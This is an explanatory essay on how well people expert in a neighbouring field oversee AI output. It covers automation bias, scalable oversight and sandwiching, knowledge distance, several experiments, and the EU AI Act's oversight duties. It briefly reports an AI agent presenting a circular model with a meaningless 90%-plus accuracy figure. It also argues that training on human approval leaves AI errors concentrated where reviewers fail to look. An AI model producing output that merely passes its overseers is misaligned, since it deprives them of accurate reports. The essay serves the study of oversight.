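# Oversight of AI by people who are expert in a neighbouring field but new to the task

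## What an adjacent expert is and what can go wrong

Human oversight of AI means having a person, the overseer, check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. The overseer can accept the output, correct it, reject it or pass it on to someone else. Regulators rely heavily on this practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a main safeguard and calls for overseers to interpret outputs, override them where necessary and watch for their own tendency to trust machines. Such frameworks barely address whether real overseers can do all this. Many overseers are skilled in a field close to the task but not in the task itself, and it is an open question how many AI errors they catch and whether they notice when they don't know enough to judge an output.

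An internist on a night shift might have to check an AI's reading of a chest X-ray that calls the lungs clear. She has seen a great many chest films and knows the patient, but she never trained as a radiologist. The AI may have missed a little air that has escaped into the chest at the very top of one lung. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) notes that physicians often overlook disease at the top of the lungs and behind the heart. A reader has to know about these blind spots to give them a second look, and her training in internal medicine may not have covered them.

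A radiologist in her place would be a task expert, someone trained and practised in the task the AI is doing. The internist is an adjacent expert because she has expertise in a neighbouring field but little training in this task. The hospital's accountant would be a novice, with no expertise in the task or any field close to it. These terms describe a person's relation to a task and don't imply a ranking. A radiologist checking an AI's plan for treating heart failure would be the adjacent expert.

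Gaube and colleagues tested almost exactly this case. They recruited 138 radiologists, whom they called task experts, and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with advice attached, and the advice was wrong in two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the experimenters labelled some of it as coming from an AI. About 42% of the internists and emergency physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, compared with 28% of the radiologists. 17% of the internists and emergency physicians rejected all the wrong advice, compared with 28% of the radiologists. With only two wrong items per person, these measures are coarse, but it is clear enough that the radiologists did better and that they were still often misled.

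### How checking goes wrong

If the internist accepts the faulty reading, that is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. If the reading had been right and she had rejected it, perhaps ordering a scan the patient did not need, that would have been under-reliance. Under-reliance gets less attention but can also be serious. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, scored 76% on diagnostic cases, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access could have got better answers from the model, but most of those answers did not end up in their diagnoses. It is unclear from the scores alone whether the physicians rejected correct suggestions or never got them from the model.

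An overseer can always reduce one kind of error by committing more of the other. Someone who rejects every reading never over-relies on the AI, but is useless as an overseer. The important quality is discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, regardless of how readily a person accepts outputs in general. Calibration is a separate quality, the match between how confident a person is and how often that person is right. A well-calibrated internist gets about 80% of readings right when she feels 80% sure of them. Both qualities can be calculated with standard formulas once there are test results to score.

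An adjacent expert can be well calibrated even if her discrimination is mediocre. An internist with this combination knows which films she cannot judge and can send those to a radiologist, whereas an overconfident internist with the same discrimination signs them off. In the X-ray experiment, both groups felt more confident about diagnoses that turned out to be correct, so the internists' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. This does not show that they were well calibrated, since a person can be surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones and still be too sure of both.

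Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without giving contrary evidence its due weight, is a well-studied cause of over-reliance. The idea comes from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, although other instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake. Later work took up the definition in *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who put pilots through simulated flights in modern cockpits. They described people using automated cues as a substitute for looking carefully. They distinguished errors of commission, where the operator follows a wrong cue, from errors of omission, where the operator misses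 a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The internist who trusts "lungs clear" and overlooks the escaped air makes an error of omission. If the AI had reported a pneumonia that was not there and she had treated it, she would have made an error of commission.

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Skitka, shows how strong the pull to follow an automated aid can be. Eighty undergraduates monitored a simulated flight display with 100 events to respond to, and half the students had an automated aid. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students who had it knew that it was imperfect and that their gauges were always right. They still followed the wrong instructions in 3.92 of the six cases on average, and they missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 among students without the aid. They did so even though they underestimated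 the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Yet the students with the aid did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses to 84. A tool can cause new errors and still be worth having, so a count of over-reliance alone is a poor way to judge any arrangement.

Experience only sometimes protects people from errors when they work with automated systems. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions lowered the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience, though the least experienced followed the suggestions most. They also cite Mosier's finding that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

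Jovchevski and colleagues argue that automation bias requires contrary evidence within the operator's reach. In the weak form the operator never looks at that evidence, and in the strong form she looks but defers to the machine anyway. An adjacent expert can fail in a third way. An internist may study the top of the lung carefully and not recognise what she sees. She accepts the error too, but the cause is missing knowledge, so the remedy is probably different. A forced pause before sign-off may help a radiologist who skims, but it probably does little for someone who would not recognise the sign after ten minutes. General instruction about AI may not help either. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed erroneous model advice, though that is one study, and it did not set out to compare neighbouring specialties.

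### When the system knows more than the overseer

In the hospital, a radiologist can usually settle the matter by morning. Research on scalable oversight deals with harder situations, looking for methods that let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the tasks that call for such methods as ones that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a body of experiments supports a conclusion is such a task, unlike checking whether a program runs.

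The argument made by Bowkis and colleagues also gives a reason to expect trouble when reviewers share a gap in their knowledge. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and mark down, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those reviewers tend to miss. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about AI systems that do safety research, but the mechanism is not specific to that field. If adjacent experts supplied the approval, the remaining mistakes would probably be concentrated in areas their own field does not teach. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems make mistakes unlike human ones, so an internist who has learned where junior colleagues slip up may look for an AI system's mistakes in the wrong places.

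Such methods are hard to study because, if the overseers cannot judge the answer, somebody else has to say whether they judged well. A 2021 proposal known as sandwiching addresses this by choosing a task on which the model sits between two groups of people, knowing more than the overseers and less than a set of experts. The overseers work with the model, using whatever help the method under study provides, and try to reach the judgement that the experts would have reached. The experts take no part until the end, when they grade the result, and no data from them may be used in training. If people who cannot program end up judging short programs about as well as software engineers do, the method has worked. In the X-ray case, the internists would be the overseers and the radiologists the experts.

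The design has two limits that matter for adjacent experts. First, it stops working where the model has overtaken the experts too, because then nobody can grade the results. Second, in its standard examples the less expert group knows almost nothing about the subject. A method that helps such novices might help an internist more, since she can follow a technical explanation, or less, if she sees no need for help, so results for novices don't show how well it would work for her.

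### Three possible relations between expertise and oversight

Knowledge of the task could affect the quality of oversight in three ways. Quality may rise steadily, with a real gain from novice to adjacent expert and another from adjacent expert to task expert. It may rise and then level off, because anyone who knows the basics can spot most AI errors. Or it may dip, with adjacent experts doing worse than novices and task experts doing best.

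This example uses invented numbers to show how the three kinds of people would differ in data. Suppose a group of each kind checks the same 100 AI readings, 20 of which contain a known error, and all three groups wrongly reject the same number of correct readings.

| Relation | Errors novices find | Errors adjacent experts find | Errors task experts find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 5 | 11 | 17 |
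| Levelling off | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Dip | 8 | 5 | 17 |

The condition about correct readings matters because a group can find more errors simply by rejecting more readings. A small study that finds no significant difference between internists and radiologists does not show that performance has levelled off. To show that, a study would have to estimate the difference precisely enough to rule out a gap that matters to patients.

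A study without novices cannot show a dip. The 2021 X-ray experiment counts against complete levelling off, since the internists and emergency physicians did worse than the radiologists, but it fits a steady rise and a dip equally well. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) found that internists and emergency physicians did as well as radiologists when the advice came with a mark on the image showing where the finding was. All the advice was correct, so a participant who agreed with everything would have scored full marks. The result therefore concerns only the use of good advice and cannot show whether performance levels off in catching bad advice.

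Adjacent experts might oversee AI less well than novices do. An adjacent expert knows enough to follow the AI's reasoning and find it plausible, but perhaps not enough to see the flaw. She may also carry over confidence from her own field, and so neither look things up nor ask. Mitchell and colleagues report that expert users over-rely on AI especially when they are slightly outside their expertise, and give the example of an experienced developer who uses an AI agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. This is suggestive, but it compares experts within their field to experts just outside it, and includes no novices. Adjacent experts would also do worse than novices only if novices were fairly careful, and Skitka's undergraduates were not, although they only had to read a gauge.

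There is direct evidence that adjacent experts catch fewer errors than task experts. There is much less evidence that their confidence makes them worse overseers than novices, and the first claim does not imply the second. To support the second claim, a study would have to test novices and adjacent experts on the same outputs and find that the adjacent experts scored lower. It would also need some sign that confidence was the reason, for instance that the adjacent experts referred fewer of the cases they got wrong.

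Even experts in the task itself may not oversee AI well. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists did the same data-science task with the same AI agent. They had to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that did not record who had left. Without guidance, the agent made up the missing label from the same variables it then used to predict it, so its reported accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless. Of the 15 people who produced a model, seven of the nine novices (78%) and four of the six experts (67%) failed to notice the problem. Participants were grouped by their own ratings of their skill, and some of the "novices" were software engineers who could also be called adjacent experts. The numbers are too small to favour any of the three relations.

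### Why adjacent experts do so much of the checking

The task in that study also shows how adjacent experts become overseers. A single request produced code, a statistical model and advice to management, and few people are task experts in all three. Mitchell and colleagues observe that a person who approves an agent's steps would need a task expert's judgement at each one. When an agent's work spans disciplines, almost any single overseer will be an adjacent expert for part of it. Adjacent experts also become overseers because task experts are scarce. A hospital may have no radiologist on the night shift, for example.

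People use AI to take on work that someone else used to do. Ma and colleagues write that 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use involves work outside the user's own occupation. They cite OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), which announced the figure in July and gives examples such as a salesperson exploring a customer dataset that an analyst might once have handled. Chin and Richmond present the full analysis in *Work at the Frontier* (2026). They randomly sampled more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users in eight occupation groups, including engineering, finance, law and marketing, and used a model to match each message to a government list of work activities. Of these messages, 61.5% concerned generic work such as writing emails, 21.8% concerned the user's own occupation and 16.8% concerned another occupation. Work from another occupation made up 43.5% of the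 non-generic messages.

The figure therefore counts messages, and "use" is a loose paraphrase. Chin and Richmond did not observe whether anyone used the output or whether a specialist reviewed it, and they warn that the sample does not represent the US workforce. The category also mixes adjacent experts with novices, since an engineer who asks for a statistical calculation and a designer who asks about a contract both count as crossing over. The figure does establish that people often ask AI for work they were not hired to do, and somebody then has to judge the answer. People may turn to AI partly because no specialist is at hand. That would fit the pattern among users with a typical volume of messages, where the share was 18.9% in workspaces of two to five seats and 16.3% in those with more than 100. The heaviest users showed no such steady pattern.

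### The order of work

A hospital that wants to know whether its internists may sign off AI readings of chest films at night can begin by estimating how much of the necessary knowledge lies outside internal medicine, which is the easiest question to answer. If the gap is very large, there is little point in going further. If it is moderate, the hospital next needs to find out whether the internists' confidence drops where their competence does, because that determines whether they will ask for help unprompted. It still has to test them by planting known errors among the readings and counting how many the internists find and how many correct readings they reject. To interpret those counts, it needs radiologists and, if possible, novices to work through the same readings. The comparison shows how large a shortfall there is for assistance to close, whether through explanations, a second model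 or more time. Other people have to check whatever the internists still cannot judge with that help, and the hospital must decide who checks which part of a reading and when a case waits for the radiologist.

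## Judging how far the overseer's expertise is from the task

Knowledge distance is the amount of knowledge an overseer needs to judge a task but does not get from her own field. Job titles give only a rough idea of it. Two internists on the same ward can differ a great deal if one spent a year reading X-rays with a radiologist. An internist can also be close to one part of a task and far from another, for instance if she is good at spotting fluid around the lungs but poor at spotting escaped air. An organisation therefore has to break the task into separate judgements and estimate the distance for each one.

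The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein explained why in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had documented errors in human judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose rapid judgements were usually good. They agreed that a person becomes skilled at a judgement under two conditions. The situation has to contain cues that reliably predict the outcome, and the person has to have practised long enough, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Years in a profession don't guarantee either condition. An internist who looks at a film at night can find out whether she was right by reading the radiologist's report the next morning. If she never opened the reports, she could look at thousands of films and learn little about her own mistakes.

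The two conditions usually hold for some of the judgements in a job and not for others, so professionals tend to be skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others. Kahneman and Klein called this the fractionation of expertise and considered it normal. One of their examples is the auditor who handles hard data such as accounts receivable well but does much worse with softer signs of fraud. They added that both professionals and those who observe them have difficulty telling where the real skill ends.

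They also discuss a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Some of their cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An experienced nurse from an adult ward would be an adjacent expert in that unit, and her training would mislead her on those cues. Knowledge distance can therefore include misleading knowledge as well as missing knowledge. This is one way adjacent experts could do worse than novices, who have no adult signs to misapply.

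### Listing the judgements

Estimating the distance starts with listing the judgements needed to check the output. Each should be specific enough that it is clear whether the overseer has made it before. For example, "can tell whether the test group is large enough" is about right, but "understands statistics" is too vague.

The second step is to go through the list with the overseer and mark the judgements she has made before and had feedback on. It helps to ask how she used to find out she had been wrong, and how long that took. If she cannot remember ever finding out, the judgement counts as unpractised, however often she has made it.

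The third step is to mark the errors that only a task expert would recognise. A task expert has to do this, because the overseer could only mark errors she already knew. Asking the expert for a general list may not work well. The neonatal nurses could not at first describe the cues they were reacting to, and researchers learned what the cues were by going through particular incidents with them. It is probably better to ask a radiologist, for example, about the last few mistakes she caught and how she noticed each one.

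Suppose a hospital wants to phone patients who are likely to miss their appointments, and an AI agent has built a statistical model that predicts who they are. The reviewer is a software engineer with ten years' experience and no training in statistics. The list might look like this.

| Judgement | Has the engineer made it before, with feedback? | Error the engineer would probably not recognise |
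|---|---|---|
| Does the code run and do what its comments describe? | Yes, daily. Crashes and failed tests expose mistakes within minutes | None |
| Did the program combine the patient records correctly? | Yes, in other systems | Incomplete records left out, and with them most of the patients who miss visits |
| Does "missed" in the records mean that the patient stayed away? | No | Visits that the clinic itself cancelled count as missed |
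| Was every input available before the appointment? | No | One input is a field that staff fill in afterwards |
| Are the test data separate from the training data? | Partly | The same patients appear in both, under different visits |
| Is the accuracy figure good? | No | The figure is no better than a trivial guess |
| Do the results support the recommendation? | No | The model works overall but fails for the patients the clinic most wants to reach |

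A clinic's no-show model illustrates the row on accuracy. If 8% of patients miss their appointments, a model that predicts everyone will attend is right 92% of the time but identifies none of the people the clinic wants to phone. An engineer may see 92% and think the model is nearly finished.

The fourth row is more dangerous. Suppose staff record a reason for absence after each missed visit, and the model uses this field as an input. In testing, the model learns that a filled-in field means a missed visit, and its accuracy is almost perfect. In use, the clinic needs the prediction before the visit, when the field is always empty, so the model is worthless. Data scientists call this leakage. The engineer's usual sources of feedback don't reveal it, since the program doesn't crash and the test results look excellent.

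Counting the rows marked "no" would give a falsely precise measure of the knowledge distance. A failure on a single row can ruin the model, so the serious rows that the engineer cannot judge matter more than the average. Some gaps are also easier to fill than others. For the fourth row, a data scientist could write a rule to find out when staff entered each input, and the engineer might be better than most people at tracing that through a database. It is harder to write a rule for judging whether the results support the recommendation. The person to ask about the third row is somebody who runs the clinic's front desk, not an engineer or a data scientist.

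The finished list is a prediction of which errors the engineer will miss, and the hospital can check the prediction later with planted errors.

### Knowledge distance in the IG Group experiment

An experiment at IG Group, a British online trading firm, provides evidence that the distance between an outsider's expertise and the task matters. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked whether generative AI lets people from one occupation do the core work of another, and whether it helps less as the knowledge distance between the occupations grows. The task was to write articles about investing for the company's website. The 78 participants were 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, mostly software developers and data scientists (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*). The analysts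 were the task experts, because they wrote such articles as part of their job. The marketers were adjacent experts, who worked in a related function and knew roughly what the analysts did but did not normally write articles. The technologists were novices at the task.

Everyone first outlined an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose which participants in each group got an AI tool built for the company. Graders marked the results from 1 to 5, using a scoring chart from IG's head of research. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports these average grades.

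| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

On the outlines, AI raised the marketers' average by 1.14 points and the technologists' by 1.03, compared with 0.30 for the analysts, and the three groups ended up level. On the articles, marketers with AI came within 0.04 points of the analysts, while the technologists stayed more than half a point behind. AI barely changed the technologists' writing grades. Those who worked without it averaged 3.42. Rand gives 3.42 as their score with AI, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the result.

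The marketers were no better than the technologists at outlining without AI. They had an advantage only in turning a draft into a good article. Edward McFowland, one of the researchers, told Rand that outlining follows a template, as technical specialists are used to doing, whereas writing is less structured. Olga Pirog, then IG's head of data and AI, told Harvard Business Review that the marketers knew what good content looked like although they had no experience of writing it. An overseer needs this kind of knowledge, so for the second step of the procedure it may be enough that a person has often judged such work and learned how it turned out, even if she has never produced any.

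*Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’*, by two of the researchers (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), draws on interviews held after the experiment to describe how technologists edited without such knowledge. They treated the article as if it were technical documentation, which ought to be short and direct. They cut phrases that sounded like marketing, although these were there to hold a reader's interest. They also shortened articles below the length that helps a page rank well in search engines, and removed the lines that invite a reader to take the next step because these seemed unnecessary. One data scientist did not understand the opening hooks the AI had suggested and "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

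Most of these edits would have improved a software manual. The technologists applied a standard of good writing that was wrong for this task, just as the adult signs of infection were wrong for the neonatal unit. Their editing was a case of under-reliance on the AI. Other technologists, according to Harvard Business Review, simply pasted in what the AI had written. We can't tell from the group's average grade which habit did more harm. Measuring the harm from editing would require grading the untouched AI drafts as well and comparing them with the edited versions.

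The experiment is the main evidence against a dip for adjacent experts. If a little knowledge were worse than none, the marketers should have done worse than the technologists, but they did much better. Their grades for writing fit the levelling-off pattern. But the experiment had only 12 analysts, split between working with and without AI, so it could easily have missed a moderate gap between analysts and marketers. The researchers also ran it in 2024 with a tool from that year, and Candelon and Bojinov themselves expect the limits they found to shift as AI improves.

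A more basic problem is that the graders marked finished articles for clarity and competent writing, not for how well participants caught errors. A marketer could polish a draft well but leave in a false statement about how a trading product works, and her grade might not suffer. Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, told Charter, a publication about work, that people using AI in a field they don't understand may catch something blatantly wrong but generally cannot improve the output. That guess about error detection is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. According to Rand, participants spent an average of 22 minutes on the articles with AI and 87 without it. The shorter time probably left less opportunity to check facts. The result therefore makes a general dip less likely but does not rule out a dip in catching errors.

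### Twenty professionals and a circular model

The data-science study by Ma and colleagues comes closer to testing error detection, because the AI's usual solution contained one specific and serious flaw. The 20 participants, five from each of four occupations at a large technology company, had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave, using a coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company had previously given the same task to job applicants, who had several days and no AI. Participants thought aloud as they worked and answered questions afterwards.

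The instructions warned participants that the label for who had left was missing and that they would have to construct it. The agent's circular solution might mark people with few meetings and little email as likely leavers, then train a model to predict that mark from those same measures. This is another form of leakage, and a reviewer can find it only by asking where the label came from.

Ma and colleagues measured expertise with 28 survey questions. Participants gave their years of experience, how often they did the work with and without AI, and their confidence in each of seven skills: exploring data, statistical analysis, building models, visualisation, handling messy data, drawing business conclusions and explaining results to non-technical people. The researchers averaged the answers and split the participants at the widest gap between scores, which gave 8 experts and 12 novices.

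| Job | Counted as experts | Recognised the circularity |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | 5 of 5 | 2 |
| Product managers | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| Software engineers | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| Designers | 0 of 5 | 0 |

Job titles are misleading here, since three people without "data scientist" in their title had enough experience to count as experts. But the survey score was no better a guide to who would find the flaw. The two product managers in the expert group scored higher than four of the five data scientists, but neither recognised the circularity. Of the two data scientists who did, one had the highest score in the study and the other had the second-lowest among the experts. The score averages seven skills, so it can hide a gap in the one that matters. A product manager may be excellent at drawing business conclusions and explaining results, but neither skill helps much with asking where a label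 came from. This is a good reason to assess overseers separately on each judgement the task requires.

Self-ratings can still reveal large differences in expertise. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) reports that 80% of the researchers it studied were highly confident in their primary field and only 27% in their secondary one, where they found AI most helpful. But such ratings are too coarse to show which errors someone would miss. People may also misjudge how they will behave. In the study by Ma and colleagues, seven of the 12 novices left more to the agent than they had said they would, and none left less, although they had been describing their usual work and this task was unfamiliar.

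The novices' notebooks, the documents holding their code and results, were about 15% more complete on average than the experts'. Half the novices handed in a fully working analysis with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. The experts' work was slightly more valid, earning 59% of the available marks to the novices' 50%. The gap in understanding was larger. The researchers asked participants whether they could recall the model, say how it defined a leaver, name the inputs, and recognise the missing label and any leakage. Experts averaged 51% on these questions and novices 22%. Four of seven experts could explain which inputs their model used, compared with one of ten novices.

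Expertise did not guarantee understanding. Three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them, a data scientist, handed the work to several subagents (additional AI agents that each take part of a job). He looked at none of their intermediate reasoning and ran out of time before he could review the result. He told the researchers that he usually worked this way. Across all participants, those who kept more of the decisions for themselves understood much more (a correlation of 0.73) and finished less (−0.59). Staying involved may produce understanding, or people who understand the work may find it easier to stay involved. Both are probably true to some extent.

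Two novices produced models without the circularity, but no novice showed any sign of recognising it, so a model without the flaw is weak evidence that the overseer checked for it. One designer read the agent's output carefully and kept reading even though she admitted she could not pick out issues, so more careful reading would not have helped her. Two other novices asked AI agents to check the work, but those agents also missed the flaw. The language model that the researchers used as a grading aid sometimes overlooked it too, and human graders had to correct the marks.

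In a separate exercise, participants reviewed a finished AI analysis without any AI help. More than half of them raised most of the flaws visible in the text. For example, 70% objected that the analysis of an AI tool's use left out the people who didn't use it. Almost nobody found the flaws that required comparing a statement with the numbers behind it. One correlation was −0.005, practically zero, but the accompanying text explained what a negative correlation would mean without stating that there was no relationship. All 20 participants missed this, including the five data scientists, who presumably knew how to read a correlation. Knowledge distance cannot explain that failure. An overseer may have every judgement on the list marked as practised and still miss an error because she doesn't compare the text with the figures.

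People tended to review the part of the work that their own job had taught them to see. In the exercises without AI, designers questioned the purpose of the analysis, product managers asked about the deliverable and its audience, and data scientists and software engineers went straight to the method. The engineers were therefore looking in roughly the right area, but none of the five recognised the circularity in the main task, which suggests that knowing where to look was not enough.

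The study shows that a flaw of this kind can get past data scientists as well as novices, and the recordings give a good idea of how, but 20 people are too few to show how often this happens. None of the 12 novices found the circularity, but the true rate among novices could still be about one in five. The two people who found it were both experts, which would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The experts' scores varied so much that the 29-point gap in understanding has a margin of error of nearly 40 points either way. Ma and colleagues therefore treat their findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

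The flaw was so hard to find that even a larger study might not have shown which of the three relations holds. If the engineers count as the adjacent experts and the designers as the novices, the study cannot rank the two groups, because neither found the flaw. An easier flaw, or several of varying difficulty, would have been more informative. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to an overseer who has an afternoon to check finished work, because the participants were building the model as well as judging it, under a tight time limit.

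The study gives a reason for caution about the IG result. The novices produced more complete notebooks but understood them less, so people can produce work that looks good without being able to find its central flaw. If the marketers' articles had contained a comparable hidden error, their high grades might not have shown whether the marketers would catch it.

### What EU law asks of an overseer

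The European Union's AI Act makes overseers' competence a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products that already need safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that build these systems, which must design them so that overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do, interpret and override their output, and stop them.

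The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not specify what they must be competent in. A hospital might take it to mean that the internist must know how to operate the AI system, or that she must be able to judge a chest film. Knowledge distance matters only on the second reading, which fits the purpose of Article 14 better, since an overseer who cannot judge the film cannot know when to override the system. Neither article requires the overseer to be a task expert. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, Article 14 also requires, in most cases, that at least two competent people separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

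These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them from August 2026, the starting date many guides still give. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. A system that reads chest X-rays would normally come under the later date, as a medical device, while a model that helps an employer decide whom to promote or dismiss would come under the earlier one. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

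The amendments left the wording of both articles unchanged, but they allow the Commission to limit Article 14 for AI in regulated products where the product's own safety law gives equal protection. That power does not extend to Article 26, so a hospital will probably still have to choose competent overseers even if the Commission limits the design rules in Article 14.

There is little official guidance on how to measure competence. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards among the reasons for the delay. One standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, came out that month, but the others for high-risk systems were still in development.

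A separate duty on AI literacy already applies to providers and deployers generally. Under the new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A course on how language models work may satisfy this duty, but it would not teach an internist what escaped air looks like at the top of a lung. To show that an overseer has the competence Article 26 requires, a hospital would need evidence specific to the task. The list of judgements could be part of that evidence, provided a radiologist has filled in the errors that the internist would not recognise.

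## Checking whether the overseer knows where their competence ends

A list of judgements can predict which errors an internist will miss, but not whether she will notice that a case is beyond her competence and call the radiologist.

Psychological studies of misplaced confidence, which people often quote as proof that a little knowledge is dangerous, measured three different kinds of partial knowledge. Someone can know a little about the task itself, as an internist does after a two-day course on chest films. She can know a great deal about a neighbouring field, as the same internist did before the course. Or she can know something about AI, which adds nothing to her knowledge of lungs. Every adjacent expert knows a neighbouring field and may have some of the other two kinds of knowledge, so it matters which kind a study measured.

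### A little knowledge of the task

In *Overconfidence among beginners*, Sanchez and Dunning (2018) asked people to diagnose invented "zombie diseases", so that nobody could have any experience with them. The symptoms were helpful but not conclusive. Participants found out after every case whether they had been right (Dunning, 2022, *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple*).

*Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*, by Duke, quotes figures from the researchers' own summary. At first, beginners were right 55% of the time and estimated 50%. A little later, they were right slightly less than 60% of the time and estimated 73%. Sanchez and Dunning call this surge in confidence the beginner's bubble. They attribute it to error-filled theories that people formed after a handful of cases. When later cases contradicted those theories, confidence levelled off for a while as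 accuracy slowly improved, then began to rise again. Four of their six studies used tasks that people learned case by case. The other two found a similar pattern in financial literacy, where young adults' opinion of their own knowledge rose sharply while their actual knowledge grew slowly with age.

These beginners became overconfident even though they had immediate feedback. An internist who reads films at night and never sees the radiologist's report has nothing to correct her theories, so her overconfidence could well last longer.

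Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, come closer to an overseer's situation, because they also looked at whether people asked for more information. They had 86 students at an American women's college diagnose illnesses such as measles and meningitis from symptoms. They randomly assigned the students to three groups: one got no help, another studied a sheet of illnesses and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and the last kept the sheet throughout. The students saw each patient's symptoms in three stages, and at each stage they chose one of four illnesses and rated their confidence.

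| Group | Confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points | Asked for more symptoms after the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| No sheet | 12 to 23 | 60% |
| Sheet for five minutes | 26 to 37 | 42% |
| Sheet throughout | 3 to 8 | 60% |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the same students could choose whether to see further symptoms. The five-minute group was the most overconfident and the least curious. It was also about nine points less accurate than either of the other groups in the first experiment, but this difference disappeared in the second.

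Lower accuracy explains part of the overconfidence in the first experiment. The five-minute group's overconfidence score was 16 points worse than that of the group without a sheet. Nine of those points came from poorer diagnoses, leaving about seven for higher confidence. In the second experiment, accuracy was about equal and a 12-point gap remained, so the briefing itself seems to have raised confidence. The group that kept the sheet is a poor stand-in for experts, because its members lacked years of practice and were no more accurate than the students without a sheet. The experiment is therefore good evidence about quick briefings but weak evidence about expertise. If a hospital prepares its internists for AI oversight with a short talk on chest films, they might become more confident without becoming more accurate.

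Lackner and colleagues found the same hump-shaped pattern in public knowledge of science in *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes towards science* (2023). They used four large surveys covering 30 years in Europe and the United States, and measured overconfidence by how often people gave a wrong answer to a factual question when they could have said they didn't know. Overconfidence peaked among people with intermediate knowledge. The measure is relevant to oversight because answering "don't know" in a survey is equivalent to referring a case to someone else. But the data were observational, so something other than knowledge, such as schooling or temperament, could explain part of the pattern.

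*Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* describes a study of professionals rather than students or survey respondents. Primary care physicians practised joint injections in simulations, and those who felt more confident after the training did slightly worse with real patients (a correlation of −0.25). This correlation accounts for only about 6% of the differences between physicians, so confidence was hardly a warning sign, and the study tested giving injections rather than checking them. Still, asking these physicians whether they felt ready would not have identified the best of them.

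### Much knowledge of a neighbouring field

The internist's main asset is her long experience of internal medicine, but the confidence it gives her may extend to films she cannot read. In related research, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people to rate their knowledge of a field such as personal finance or geography, and then to say how well they knew a list of terms from it, some of which were made up. People who thought they knew the field well claimed more knowledge of the invented terms. *Experts Cannot Help Overstating Their Expertise*, a summary written for security professionals, reports that a warning about bogus items did not weaken this link, so the participants were probably not bluffing. A high opinion of one's own knowledge can cause these false claims. In one experiment, people claimed familiarity with more places that don't exist after the researchers boosted their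 opinion of their geographical knowledge.

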